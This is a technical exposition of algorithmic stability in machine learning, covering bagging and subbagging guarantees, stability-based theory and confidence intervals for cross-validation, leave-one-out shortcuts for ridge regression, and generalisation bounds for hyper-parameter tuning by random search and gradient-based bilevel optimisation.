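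E[g | Iᵢ = 1] − E[g] = Cov(g, Iᵢ)/(1 − p).

If the Iᵢ were independent, the squares of these n covariances would add up to at most p(1 − p) Var(g), by Bessel's inequality. Since g lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the squared changes add up to at most p/(4(1 − p)). Dividing by n bounds their average. Bags of fixed size make the Iᵢ slightly dependent, which replaces n with n − 1 in this bound. A bag's prediction cannot depend heavily on the presence of each of many examples, though it can depend heavily on one or slightly on each of many.

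The argument uses boundedness only to limit the variance of g. If predictions are unbounded, the user can clip them to the range of the training labels. At most two of the n possible deletions can change that range, so clipping adds at most 2/n to δ, and the limit on the change in a prediction becomes ε times the length of the range.

The guarantee is an average over deletions, so deleting a single example can still change a prediction by as much as p. This happens if the base algorithm outputs 1 for inputs in its bag and 0 for all others. The ensemble then outputs p at every training input, and deleting an example lowers the output at its input to 0. Bagging provides hypothesis stability for losses with bounded slope but not pointwise hypothesis stability, so the ensemble's training error can be far below its risk.

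The guarantee also limits the change only to order 1/√n, whereas the mean of n labels changes by order 1/n. Soloff and colleagues constructed a base algorithm for which subbagging comes within a factor of about π of their upper bound on δε², so a much better guarantee would have to assume something about the base algorithm.

### How large the subsamples should be, and how many

The table gives the limits for 10,000 examples and an average over all bags.

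| Bag size | Root-mean-square change | Share of examples that can move the prediction by more than 0.05 | Largest change from one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0005 | none | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.0017 | 0.11% | 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 9,000 | 0.015 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 9,900 | 0.050 | 99% | 0.99 |

Earlier theory relied on the largest change a deletion could cause, which led some researchers to recommend bags that are a shrinking fraction of the data. If protection against a typical deletion is enough, bags of half the data already do well. Shrinking the bags from 5,000 examples to 1,000 reduces an already small change, but each base model then sees a fifth as much data. Classical bagging, which draws n examples with replacement, includes about 63% of the data in each bag, and its bound on the mean-square change is about 1.7 times the bound for half-size bags.

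Real algorithms may tolerate much larger bags than the table suggests. Edelhertz and colleagues found that a neural network was about as stable with 95% of the data in each bag as with 50%. They found no simple formula for the best fraction and recommended trial and error. Putting half the data in each bag seems a reasonable place to start, with larger bags if accuracy suffers.

The number of bags, B, involves no such trade-off. More bags bring the ensemble closer to the ideal average, and the only cost is computation. With B random bags, the ensemble's predictions satisfy the guarantee with

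ε + √((2/B) ln(4/δ′)) in place of ε, and δ + δ′ in place of δ,

for any δ′ > 0. For ε = 0.05 and δ = δ′ = 0.01, about 4,800 bags keep these numbers down to 0.1 and 0.02. The random error of an average over B bags has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√B), which is 0.05 for 100 bags and 0.005 for 10,000. For half-size bags, it can therefore take about as many bags as there are training examples to bring this noise down to the level of the deletion effect. If the base models mostly agree at an input, far fewer will do. A user can check by training a second ensemble on the same data and comparing the two.

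### Other changes to the data

In *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023), Liang and Barber extended the bagging guarantee to cover the deletion of several examples at once. In *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (September 2026), Barber and Samworth extended it much further by separating the change in the data from the form of averaging that protects against it.

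In their framework, a perturbation is any random pair of datasets S and S′, the original and the changed version. The ensemble applies some random noise to its data before each run, such as drawing a bag, and averages the outputs. For any base algorithm with outputs between 0 and 1, the mean-square difference between the ensemble's outputs on S and S′ is at most a quarter of

max over f of E (f̄(S) − f̄(S′))²,

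where f is any function of a dataset with values between −1 and 1, and f̄ is its average over the ensemble's noise. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, and the paper writes it as an operator norm.) The theorem itself is almost immediate, because the base algorithm's output, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, is one such f. Its value is that the base algorithm has dropped out, and what remains is a calculation about the perturbation and the noise. Barber and Samworth carried it out for deleted, corrupted and missing data.

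| Perturbation | Form of averaging | Limit on the mean-square change |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one random example | Random subsamples | p/(4(n − 1)(1 − p)) |
| Corrupting s of n values, all between −b and b | Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to every value | (s/4n)(exp(4b²s/τ²) − 1) |
| Losing part of the data | Hiding further parts, by combining a Poisson number of random patterns with mean k | c/k |

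For missing data, c measures how much more likely a pattern of missing values can be in reality than in the simulation. It is 1 if the simulation matches reality and the pattern does not depend on the data.

For deletion, the framework recovers the bagging guarantee. Protecting against corrupted or missing data can require running the algorithm on much noisier or less complete data. Suppose one of 10,000 values is corrupted and all values lie between −1 and 1. With τ = 1, the root-mean-square change is at most 0.037, but with τ = 0.5 the bound is useless, so the noise in each run must be about as large as the data. If 1% of the data is typically missing and k = 20, each run lacks about 18% of the data, and the guarantee is still only 0.22.

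These bounds are still far sharper than those from privacy, which also relies on noise to mask a change. For bags half the size of the dataset, a privacy argument limits the root-mean-square change to 0.5 for any n, while the bound here is 0.005 for n = 10,000. Privacy requires each pair of datasets to be hard to tell apart using any function, while the stability bound uses the same function f for all pairs.

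Barber and Samworth also proved that every algorithm with outputs between 0 and 1 is an average of this kind over some other algorithm, for which their bound is exact. The proof doesn't show how to construct a useful ensemble. They leave open how much of the base algorithm's performance each form of averaging loses, and whether the framework can give useful guarantees for changes to a hyper-parameter, which could count as part of the data.

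### What averaging costs

An ensemble that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly stable, so the stability guarantee alone is no reason to use bagging. For squared error, the ensemble's error is never higher than the average error of its members. But each member trains on less data, so the ensemble should be compared with a single model trained on all of it. Bagging is often more accurate than that model when the base algorithm is unstable. Yves Grandvalet's explanation is that bagging evens out the influence of the training examples, and Edelhertz and colleagues adopt it. The most influential examples are often outliers, and reducing their influence then improves accuracy. If they are unusually informative instead, bagging can make the predictor worse.

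Averaging over models all trained on the full dataset would avoid the loss of data. Edelhertz and colleagues tried this with several thousand decision trees that fit the training set almost as well as the best one, after grouping near-duplicates. On home-credit data, this reduced the average instability of the predicted labels from 0.041 to 0.005, as did subbagging. On synthetic data designed to favour the new method, it reduced instability from 0.275 to 0.080, but subbagging reduced it to 0.033, so there is little reason so far to prefer the new method.

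Computation is the more serious obstacle for large models. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, training on 4,800 half-size bags takes as much computation as 2,400 ordinary training runs. Bags containing 1% of the data would reduce this to 48 runs, but the models trained on them would usually be much less accurate.

Averaging can make an already stable algorithm less stable. In the cause-of-death study, subbagging raised the decision tree's instability under single deletions from 0.002 to 0.013, although it lowered the instability under resampling from 0.317 to 0.125. Edelhertz and colleagues attribute such increases to the finite number of bags. With naive Bayes, another stable classifier, two ensembles trained on identical data disagreed about as often as two whose data differed in one example. These results are consistent with the theorem, because it concerns averaged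 probabilities, whereas the study counted changes in the predicted label.

### When the output is a choice

Averaged probabilities can be stable even when the choice of the most probable label is not. If two labels have averaged probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, a shift of little more than 0.001 in each, in opposite directions, reverses the choice. Using more bags reduces the random noise, but the gap between the two probabilities can be smaller than the noise that remains. At the most ambiguous test input for naive Bayes, the measured instability was 0.980 with 500 bags and 0.985 with 2,500. Stability selection has the same weakness at its cut-off, because a small shift can remove a variable whose selection frequency is just above it.

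In *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (2024), Soloff, Barber and Willett propose returning every label that is nearly tied for first place. Their rule includes a label if moving the vector of probabilities by less than ε would put that label ahead by ε/√2. With two labels, the rule returns both when their probabilities differ by less than ε/√2, which is 0.035 for ε = 0.05. Each probability then has to change by at least 0.035 for the output to switch from only one label to only the other. Combined with bagging, the rule provably stabilises any classifier, in the sense that the sets returned before and after deleting a training example nearly always share a label.

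With a realistic number of bags, the proof guarantees little. For the 500 bags, five labels and 6,115 examples of the cause-of-death study, the bound guarantees nothing for any ε below 0.43. In experiments, though, Edelhertz and colleagues found that combining subbagging with the new rule usually brought instability close to zero. They counted two sets as agreeing if one contained the other. The improvement was much smaller under a stricter measure that penalises any difference between the sets.

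A set of two labels is useful if a person can examine the case further, but a set of two models or hyper-parameter settings is less useful when only one can be used. Any fixed tie-breaking rule brings back the sudden jump at a different point.

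## Cross-validation and the stability it relies on

Stability bounds are usually too loose to give a useful estimate of a particular predictor's risk, so people estimate it from examples that were not used in training. Cross-validation does this without permanently setting any data aside. In k-fold cross-validation, the user splits the n training examples into k folds of m = n/k examples each. The user runs the algorithm k times, leaving out a different fold each time, and scores each resulting predictor on the fold that was left out. The cross-validation error is the average of the n resulting losses. When k = n, each fold is a single example and the average is called the leave-one-out error. The user then trains once more on all n examples and keeps that predictor, A(S).

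### What cross-validation estimates

Each of the k scored predictors is trained on only n − m examples, so none of them is A(S). Their scores are informative about A(S) only if adding the m held-out examples to the training set hardly changes the loss.

On average, cross-validation gives exactly the right answer for the smaller training set. In the leave-one-out case, zᵢ is independent of S∖i, so the expected loss on it is the expected risk of a predictor trained on n − 1 examples. This is true for every i, and therefore

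E[(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(A(S∖i), zᵢ)] = E R(A(S∖1)).

The same argument with k folds gives the expected risk after training on n − m examples, which is often very close to the expected risk after training on n. If the algorithm predicts the mean of n labels with variance v, its expected squared error on a new label is v(1 + 1/n), so ten folds overestimate it by v/(9n), or about 0.1% of v for 100 labels. But the difference can be large, as it is for the earlier algorithm that predicts 0 when n is even and 1 when n is odd. If every label is 0 and n is even, its leave-one-out error is 1 and its risk is 0.

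An unbiased estimate can also be far off on any one dataset. The n losses are not independent, because each example is held out once and helps to train the other predictors. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, propose the majority rule as a benchmark for this problem. Suppose labels are fair coin flips, so the rule's risk is always 1/2. If a training set has 50 labels of each kind, deleting any example leaves the other label in the majority. Every leave-one-out prediction is then wrong, and the leave-one-out error is 1. This happens on 8% of datasets of size 100 and accounts for most of the estimate's root-mean-square error of 0.15. An estimate from an independent test set of 100 examples would have a root-mean-square error of 0.05.

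Stability limits such failures. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, gives a version of a result by Bousquet and Elisseeff. If a symmetric algorithm has hypothesis stability β under removal and its loss is at most M, then

E(leave-one-out error − R(A(S)))² ≤ M²/n + 6Mβ.

The proof starts by expanding the square. Apart from a remainder of at most M²/n, each term is an expected product of losses at two different examples. The training sets behind these losses differ by only one or two examples. If such differences had no effect on the algorithm's output, we could swap the examples and the products would cancel. Two pairs of products remain, and stability limits each pair to 3Mβ.

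### Loss stability and mean-square stability

Sharper statements about cross-validation use squared changes in the loss when an independent draw replaces one example. Mean-square stability is

γ_ms = (1/n) Σᵢ E[(ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z))²].

Loss stability, γ_loss, has the same form, but subtracts the predictor's risk from its loss, using ℓ(A(S), z) − R(A(S)) in place of ℓ(A(S), z). (In cross-validation, n here is the size of the reduced training set. Nachum and colleagues use the name "loss stability" for something else, the average change in risk.)

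For a given pair S and Sⁱ, the first measure averages the squared change in loss over test points. The second, loss stability, takes the variance of that change, so it is never larger than the first. It is zero if replacing a training point raises the loss equally at every test point, because the held-out losses and the risk then rise by the same amount.

The 1-nearest-neighbour rule is stable in both senses, even though its training error is always zero. Replacing one example can change the prediction at z only if the old or the new example is the closest to z among all n + 1 examples. This has probability 2/(n + 1), so under the 0-1 loss both measures are at most 2/(n + 1). The rule's hypothesis stability is at most 1/n, so the bound above becomes 7/n. With 10,000 examples, the leave-one-out error is typically within 0.026 of the risk, close to what Rogers and Wagner's bound gives.

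### Confidence intervals

An estimated risk of 0.10 is more useful with a margin of error. The usual formula for the margin of error of an average assumes that the terms are independent, and in cross-validation they are not. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) proved in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* that the formula still works if the algorithm is stable enough.

Let R̂ be the cross-validation error and R̄ the average risk of the k predictors that it scores. Let σ² be the variance, over test points z, of the loss at z averaged over training sets. If

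γ_loss = o(σ²/n),

meaning that nγ_loss/σ² tends to zero as n grows, then under a mild condition on extreme losses, √n(R̂ − R̄)/σ approaches a standard normal distribution. The proof replaces each held-out loss, minus the risk of its predictor, with its average over all possible training sets. What remains is a sum of independent terms, to which the ordinary central limit theorem applies. The replacement adds an error, and after scaling by √n its variance is at most (3/2)n(1 − 1/k)γ_loss.

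A 95% confidence interval for R̄ is therefore R̂ ± 1.96σ̂/√n. Under slightly stronger conditions, σ̂² can be the variance of the n held-out losses. For the 0-1 loss this variance is R̂(1 − R̂), so a cross-validation error of 0.10 on 10,000 examples has a margin of ±0.006, the same as an independent test set of 10,000 would give. Scoring only one fold of 1,000 examples would give a margin of ±0.019.

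The interval covers R̄, not the risk of A(S), and the guarantee holds only in the limit of large n. The stability condition is also strict enough that 1-nearest neighbour fails it when labels are noisy, although Bayle and colleagues mention that method as one that overfits but is still suitably stable. If the correct label is always 1 and each recorded label is wrong with probability 0.2, then γ_loss is about 0.64/n and σ² is 0.058, so nγ_loss/σ² stays near 11 however large n is. The leave-one-out error still approaches the risk, but the theorem does not justify the interval.

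To test whether one algorithm beats another, the user applies the same theory to the first algorithm's loss minus the second's on each held-out example. The user concludes, at the 5% level, that the first algorithm is better if the average difference is below −1.645σ̂/√n.

Bayle and colleagues tried their intervals and tests on particle-physics and flight-delay data, with ten folds and 500 training sets at each of several sizes from 700 to 11,000 examples. They used random forests, small neural networks, and logistic or ridge regression. Their intervals covered the target close to 95% of the time, even with 700 examples, and were narrower than the common alternatives. Their test was consistently the most powerful in the main comparisons, and its false positive rate stayed below 5%. For ridge regression, they also computed intervals from an explicit finite-sample stability bound, and the narrowest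 of these was 91 times as wide as the widest interval from their own method. These results are encouraging for very stable algorithms, which Bayle and colleagues chose deliberately, using trees with a single split and strong penalties for the other methods.

### How many folds to use

Common advice about the number of folds weighs the bias from smaller training sets against the correlation between folds. Nachum and colleagues made this precise. For a symmetric algorithm, the mean-square error of k-fold cross-validation is

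E(R̂ − R(A(S)))² = E(R̄ − R(A(S)))² + ((k − 1)/k) Cov(R̂₁, R̂₂) + v/n + C.

The first term, squared loss stability, measures how far the average risk of the k reduced predictors is from the risk of the final predictor. R̂₁ and R̂₂ are the average losses on two different folds, and v is the average variance of one predictor's loss over test points. The correction C is small if the risk varies little from one training set to another.

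The dominant term depends on the algorithm. For the majority rule with fair coin flips, the risk is always 1/2, so the first term and C are zero and only the covariance depends on k. Their formula for the covariance gives these values for 10,000 examples.

| Folds | Root-mean-square error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0064 |
| 5 | 0.0070 |
| 10 | 0.0077 |
| 100 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 (leave-one-out) | 0.045 |

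An independent test set of the same size would have an error of 0.005. Nachum and colleagues point out that three folds minimise the covariance. Two folds give a slightly smaller total error, because the factor (k − 1)/k is then only 1/2.

The opposite case is an algorithm that learns an exact linear rule with 95 unknown coefficients, in arithmetic modulo the prime 101, from 100 noiseless examples. If several rules fit the data, the algorithm picks one at random. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on 90 examples, too few to determine the rule, so nearly every predictor it scores is wrong on 99% of inputs. The final predictor is trained on all 100 examples and is almost certainly perfect. Leave-one-out trains on 99 examples, and its error estimate of zero is correct.

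There is therefore no best k for all problems. The majority rule also gives a lower bound on the error of cross-validation for empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in binary classification. If every input is the same point and its labels are fair coin flips, ERM has to predict the majority label. So for every ERM algorithm, the worst-case mean-square error of k-fold cross-validation is at least of order √k/n, while an independent test set of n examples achieves order 1/n. Nachum and colleagues constructed an algorithm that does even worse, which alternates between predicting 0 and 1 as the number of 1s in its training set grows. Its folds are so strongly correlated that the mean-square error is of order k/n, the same order as scoring a single fold. Averaging over many folds reduces its mean-square error by a factor of about six at most, however large n is.

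Cornec derived a formula for the split by minimising an upper bound on the error. The held-out fraction should be proportional to (s²n)^(−1/3), where s grows with the algorithm's instability. If s is eight times larger, the held-out fraction should be a quarter as large. Under a stronger stability condition, leave-one-out is best for large n. The linear rule fits this advice, but the majority rule does not. It is unstable near a tie, so the formula would have it hold out less data, yet it does better with few folds, which hold out more.

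Five or ten folds seem a sensible default. In the majority example they do nearly as well as the best choice, while leave-one-out does much worse. More folds are worth the extra computation if accuracy is still rising quickly with the amount of data, which a user can check by training on 80% and 90% of it. Leave-one-out is also attractive for smooth methods such as ridge regression, where it takes little extra computation. Bayle and colleagues found that leave-one-out intervals for ridge regression were almost identical to those from ten folds.

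### Leave-one-out for ridge regression from one fit

Ridge regression picks the weights w that minimise (1/n) Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖². Its fitted values are linear in the labels:

ŷᵢ = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼyⱼ, where H = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and the rows of X are the inputs. The diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ, called the leverage, is the weight that example i has in its own prediction.

*Ridge Regularization* (2020) gives a short derivation due to Gene Golub, Michael Heath and Grace Wahba. Let pᵢ be the prediction at xᵢ after training without example i. Now add an invented example (xᵢ, pᵢ) to the remaining n − 1. The existing solution predicts it perfectly, so the new loss term is zero there and cannot be lower anywhere else. The solution therefore stays the same, and pᵢ is also the fitted value on a dataset of n examples in which pᵢ replaces yᵢ:

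pᵢ = Σ_{j≠i} Hᵢⱼyⱼ + Hᵢᵢpᵢ = ŷᵢ − Hᵢᵢyᵢ + Hᵢᵢpᵢ.

Rearranging gives

yᵢ − pᵢ = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − Hᵢᵢ).

One fit therefore gives all n leave-one-out residuals. The formula keeps the total penalty nλ fixed when an example is removed, which is equivalent to using a slightly larger λ on n − 1 examples. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) reaches the same result by updating the matrix inverse, which also gives the weights after each deletion. *A New Formula for Faster Computation of the K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2022) states that for least squares with an intercept, the denominator becomes 1 − hᵢ − 1/n, where hᵢ is the leverage without the intercept. For many other smooth models, derivatives give a close approximation.

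For five examples with a single input and no intercept, the fitted weight is 0.3 when λ = 0 and 0.15 when λ = 2. For the first example with λ = 0, the ordinary residual is −1.4 and the leverage is 0.4, so the leave-one-out residual is −1.4/0.6 = −2.33.

| x | y | Leave-one-out residual, λ = 0 | Leave-one-out residual, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −2.33 | −2.13 |
| −1 | 2 | 2.56 | 2.26 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
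| 1 | −1 | −1.44 | −1.21 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The average squared training error is 1.82 for λ = 0 and 1.87 for λ = 2; it is always lowest with no penalty. The leave-one-out error is 2.90 for λ = 0 and 2.37 for λ = 2, so λ = 2 is the better choice by that measure.

A single example can strongly influence this choice. Hellton, Lingjærde and De Bin (2019), in *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter*, vary the weight of one example's leave-one-out error and track how the best λ changes. In the table, only the last example has a smaller error without the penalty, and giving it more weight would lower the chosen λ. If one example largely determines λ, the user should check that example before trusting the result.

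### When two settings are too close to call

In the ridge example, the five differences in squared error (λ = 0 minus λ = 2) are 0.93, 1.41, 0, 0.62 and −0.32. Their mean is 0.53 with a standard error of 0.28, so the formula gives a 95% interval from −0.02 to 1.07. Five examples are far too few for a theorem about large n, but the arithmetic is the same for a large dataset. The standard error of the mean difference is much smaller than those of the two separate estimates, 1.18 and 0.92, because examples that are hard for one setting tend to be hard for the other, and this shared variation cancels when we take differences example by example.

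The same cancellation makes the stability condition harder to meet. For a single algorithm, σ² is usually a constant set by the noise in the data. Two similar settings have nearly equal losses at every test point, so σ² for their difference is very small, and the difference must be proportionately more stable. In their 2020 experiments, Bayle and colleagues weakened the neural network's penalty and grew deeper trees. The intervals for each individual algorithm remained accurate, but the test comparing the two produced too many false positives.

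Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, proved that this can happen in a very simple case. They compared two Lasso fits with nearly equal penalties on data from a linear model with independent Gaussian inputs and at least one true weight equal to zero. In one of their settings, with 10,000 training examples, the penalties correspond to λ = 0.02 and 0.0202. Each fit is stable enough by itself, but for the difference between them, nγ_loss/σ² grows at least as fast as √n, so more data makes the problem worse.

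The thresholds in the Lasso cause this. The larger penalty shrinks a weight further, by an amount of order 1/n, if the weight is nonzero in both fits, and the fits agree on the weight if it is zero in both. Replacing one example can move a weight from one case to the other, with probability of order 1/√n when the true weight is zero. The expected squared change is then of order 1/n² · 1/√n, while σ² is only of order 1/n². In simulations with six zero weights out of ten, the estimated variance was too small and the confidence intervals missed the true difference far too often. The same happened when an inner round of cross-validation chose the base penalty. Comparisons of two ridge penalties met the condition in the simulations. So did comparisons of soft-thresholding, a close relative of the Lasso, when no true weight was zero.

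If the difference may not be stable, Bayle and colleagues offer a safer interval. The user computes a 97.5% interval for each setting. The lower limit for the difference is the lower end of the first interval minus the upper end of the second, and the upper limit is the upper end of the first minus the lower end of the second. The result is valid in large samples whenever the two separate intervals are, but it is wider because it ignores the variation the settings share. In the ridge example it runs from about −4.2 to 5.2.

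If the interval for the difference contains zero, the lower score is only weak evidence that its setting is better. Cross-validation tends to favour settings with slightly too little regularisation, so a common remedy is the one-standard-deviation rule, which picks the simplest setting whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. A more principled version picks the simplest member of a model confidence set, which contains every setting that cannot be distinguished from the best using the data. Lei reports that this identifies the right variables in classical regression problems where ordinary k-fold cross-validation does not. In those problems, the risks of the right model and a slightly larger one differ by about as much as the noise in the comparison, however much data there is.

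If only predictions matter, choosing the worse of two such models reduces accuracy only slightly, so the user can reasonably take whichever setting needs less compute. This assumes that the user fixed the two settings in advance, because the lowest score among hundreds of candidates underestimates the true error.

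## Hyper-parameter tuning as part of the learning algorithm

Someone who tries many settings and keeps the best one has run a larger algorithm than the one that trained the final predictor. The whole procedure takes a training set S and a validation set V of m examples, and returns a hyper-parameter setting h together with a predictor f:

A(S, V) = (h, f).

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021) define tuning this way in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*. They assume that the validation examples come from the same distribution as future data, but allow the training examples to come from a different one, for instance one with noisier labels. They therefore compare the risk with the validation error, the average loss on V, and study the effect of changing one validation example.

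The procedure has uniform stability β on validation if, for every training set, replacing one example in V changes the expected loss at any test point by at most β. The earlier swap argument works with V in place of S, so the expected difference between the risk and the validation error, which this section calls "the gap", is at most β.

### Picking a winner is unstable

Suppose a user chooses between λ = 0 and λ = 1 for the one-number predictor c = ȳ/(1 + λ) by comparing their squared error on a validation set. If the training labels average 0.6, the two candidates predict 0.6 and 0.3. The candidate closer to the average validation label has the lower error, so the choice switches when that average crosses 0.45. If 4,501 of 10,000 validation labels are 1 and the rest are 0, the user picks 0.6. Changing one 1 to a 0 produces a tie, and a user who breaks ties in favour of the stronger penalty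 picks 0.3. The loss on a new label of 1 then rises from 0.16 to 0.49.

Each candidate is stable by itself (with 100 training labels, β is 0.02 for λ = 0 and 0.01 for λ = 1), and the validation data do not affect either candidate's prediction. But the tuned procedure's β with respect to the validation data is at least 0.33. More validation data does not lower this bound, because the two candidates can be this close to a tie on a validation set of any size.

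### Why the gap can still be small

The training data determine both candidates before V is used, so each validation error is an average of m independent losses. Choosing the candidate with the lower validation error can overfit V only through the sampling error in these two averages.

For T candidates, let Xₜ be the risk of candidate t minus its validation error. Hoeffding's lemma, which also underlies McDiarmid's inequality, gives E exp(sXₜ) ≤ exp(s²M²/(8m)). The largest of the T values exp(sXₜ) is at most their sum, so for every s > 0

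E max Xₜ ≤ (ln T)/s + sM²/(8m).

With the best choice of s, the expected gap of the winner is at most

M √(ln T/(2m)).

This is Bao and colleagues' bound for choosing the best of T candidates on one validation set, which they call cross-validation. For 10,000 validation examples and M = 1, it is 0.006 with two candidates, 0.015 with 100 and 0.021 with 10,000. (Without the constants, the order √(ln T/m) gives 0.02 for 100 candidates.)

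In the two-candidate example, the gap is more than fifty times smaller than the uniform stability. Uniform stability is sufficient for a small gap but not necessary. The jump happens only when the candidates are almost exactly tied on the validation set, which is rare with random data. Average replace-one stability weights such jumps by their probability, so it is small here.

The same bound limits how much worse the winner can be, on average, than the best candidate, meaning the one with the lowest risk. The winner's validation error is no higher than the best candidate's, and the best candidate's validation error equals its risk on average. So the winner's expected risk exceeds the best candidate's by at most the expected gap between the winner's risk and its validation error.

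The selected candidate's validation error still tends to underestimate its risk. If 100 candidates all have a risk of 0.10 and make their errors independently, the lowest of their validation errors on 10,000 examples will be about 0.0925. Real candidates usually share many errors, which makes the bias smaller.

The proof also assumes that the user chose the candidates without looking at V, but many people study each result before deciding what to try next. Suppose each trial reveals only whether it beat the best one so far. A fixed plan for T such trials can lead to at most 2ᵀ different candidates, and replacing T with 2ᵀ in the bound gives M√(T ln 2/(2m)). For 100 trials that is 0.059, about four times the bound for candidates listed in advance. This is a worst case, but users who see the full scores have even more opportunity to overfit.

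### Tuning by gradient descent

Trial and error does not scale to thousands of hyper-parameters. Bao and colleagues show that if random search runs T trials over d hyper-parameters between 0 and 1, the lowest validation loss it finds exceeds the lowest possible one by at most L√d/T^(1/d) on average. L is the Lipschitz constant of the validation loss as a function of the hyper-parameters. With L = 1 and 10,000 trials, the bound is 0.014 for two hyper-parameters and 1.3 for ten. The second bound is uninformative if the loss lies between 0 and 1.

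Gradient-based tuning treats hyper-parameter choice as a bilevel optimisation problem and uses two nested loops. The inner loop trains the model for K steps with the current hyper-parameters. The outer loop differentiates the validation loss through that entire training run, changes the hyper-parameters by a small step to reduce the loss, and restarts the training. The outer loop repeats T times, so T is again the number of training runs.

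The outer loop is just SGD, with the hyper-parameters as its parameters and V as its training set. Bao and colleagues could therefore reuse Hardt and colleagues' argument for non-convex losses, in which two runs stay identical until SGD draws the changed example. If the outer learning rate is at most c/t at step t, and c is at most M/(2L²), then (rounding 1 − 1/m to 1)

β ≤ (2cL²/m) · (1 + ((TM/(2cL²))^κ − 1)/κ), where κ = cH/(cH + 1)

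and H is the smoothness of the validation loss as a function of the hyper-parameters. The table gives the bounds on the gap for m = 10,000, M = L = 1 and c = 1/2.

| Training runs T | Best of T candidates | Gradient-based, H = 1 | Gradient-based, H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.0012 | 0.0055 |
| 10,000 | 0.021 | 0.0063 | 0.26 |

With 100 times more validation data, the gradient-based bounds would be 100 times smaller, while the bound for picking the best candidate would be only 10 times smaller. However, the gradient-based bounds grow much faster with T.

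They also depend on the number of inner steps, because L and H describe the validation loss after K steps of training. A model with a single weight θ, starting at zero, shows how. Suppose the training loss is −aθ²/2 + hθ, a hill that the hyper-parameter h tilts. Each step multiplies θ by 1 + ηa and subtracts ηh. A small change in h therefore moves the trained weight by

((1 + ηa)^K − 1)/a

times as much. With η = 0.1 and a = 1, this factor is 1.6 after 10 steps, 116 after 50 and about 14,000 after 100. If the loss is a valley, aθ²/2 + hθ, the factor never exceeds 1/a for small η, and if it is a plain slope, hθ, the factor is ηK. Bao and colleagues' general results follow the same pattern. Their bound on the gap can grow exponentially with K for non-convex training losses, grows as K² for convex ones, and stays constant for strongly convex ones.

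The exponential growth is limited, though, if each outer step uses one random validation example. The search then draws the changed example with probability at most T/m, and if it doesn't, the result is the same. So β is at most MT/m however large K is, which is 0.01M for 100 outer steps and 10,000 validation examples. With batches of b examples, the limit is bMT/m. This argument gives no useful limit for an outer loop that uses all of V at every step, and Bao and colleagues' bound for that case also grows exponentially with T.

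### Overfitting the validation set in practice

Bao and colleagues tested both methods on two tasks. In feature learning, the hyper-parameters were the roughly 200,000 weights of a layer that turned images of handwritten characters into features, and the inner loop trained a small network on those features. They used 500 training, 100 validation and 1,000 test images from 100 classes. In data reweighting, the hyper-parameters were the individual weights of 2,000 training digits, half of which had wrong labels. The aim was to learn from 200 validation images which labels to trust.

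Gradient-based tuning overfitted on both tasks when it ran many inner and outer steps. In feature learning with K = 256 inner steps, the validation loss kept falling while the test loss rose. With K = 1 and few outer steps, the method underfitted. In data reweighting, reducing the inner learning rate η from 0.3 to 0.1 delayed overfitting, which then appeared at 1,024 inner steps. This is consistent with sensitivity growing as (1 + ηa)^K.

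Random search showed no overfitting, even with 10,000 candidates. But in feature learning it barely reduced the validation loss and its test loss was relatively poor, so a smaller gap between validation and test loss did not mean better performance. On a toy problem with four hyper-parameters, ten training examples and two validation examples, both methods fitted the validation data well, and gradient-based tuning had the higher test loss. These results agree with the direction the theory predicts, but they can't confirm the bound's exact form because the experiments used constant outer learning rates and the theorem requires rates that shrink as 1/t.

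Weight decay in either loop provably improves the bound. Decay in the outer loop reduces the exponent κ, and decay in the inner loop slows the build-up of sensitivity from step to step. In the experiments, either kind usually reduced overfitting, but neither was consistently better. Using both was usually slightly worse than using the better one alone, and very strong decay could make training unstable. Because the tuning procedure has hyper-parameters of its own, Bao and colleagues chose the decay strengths and learning rates on another held-out set, as large as V.

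### Later bounds and a way to reduce the noise

Restarting the training at every outer step is wasteful, so many methods continue from the previous weights. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (Ding, Lei and colleagues, 2022) proves bounds for this case, in which both the weights and the hyper-parameters carry the effect of a changed example into later steps. With one inner step per outer step, the bound is of order 1/m if both losses are strongly convex. For non-convex losses and learning rates of c/t, it has the same form as before, T^κ/m with κ below 1. If the losses are only convex, the bound contains a factor of at least 2^(T/2), which exceeds 10,000 after 27 steps. The earlier convex argument fails because the two loops minimize different functions, so a step on shared examples can increase the distance between two runs. The paper also applies the sharper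 high-probability theory to validation data, which gives a gap of order β log m + M/√m instead of β√m.

They argue that Bao and colleagues' proof is flawed because it treats the trained weights as independent of the hyper-parameters. This objection seems mistaken. Bao and colleagues define L and H for the validation loss after training, so these constants already include the effect of the hyper-parameters on the weights. The 2024 conference paper *Lower Bounds of Uniform Stability in Gradient-Based Bilevel Algorithms for Hyperparameter Optimization*, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, builds on the same step-by-step bound and shows that it is tight.

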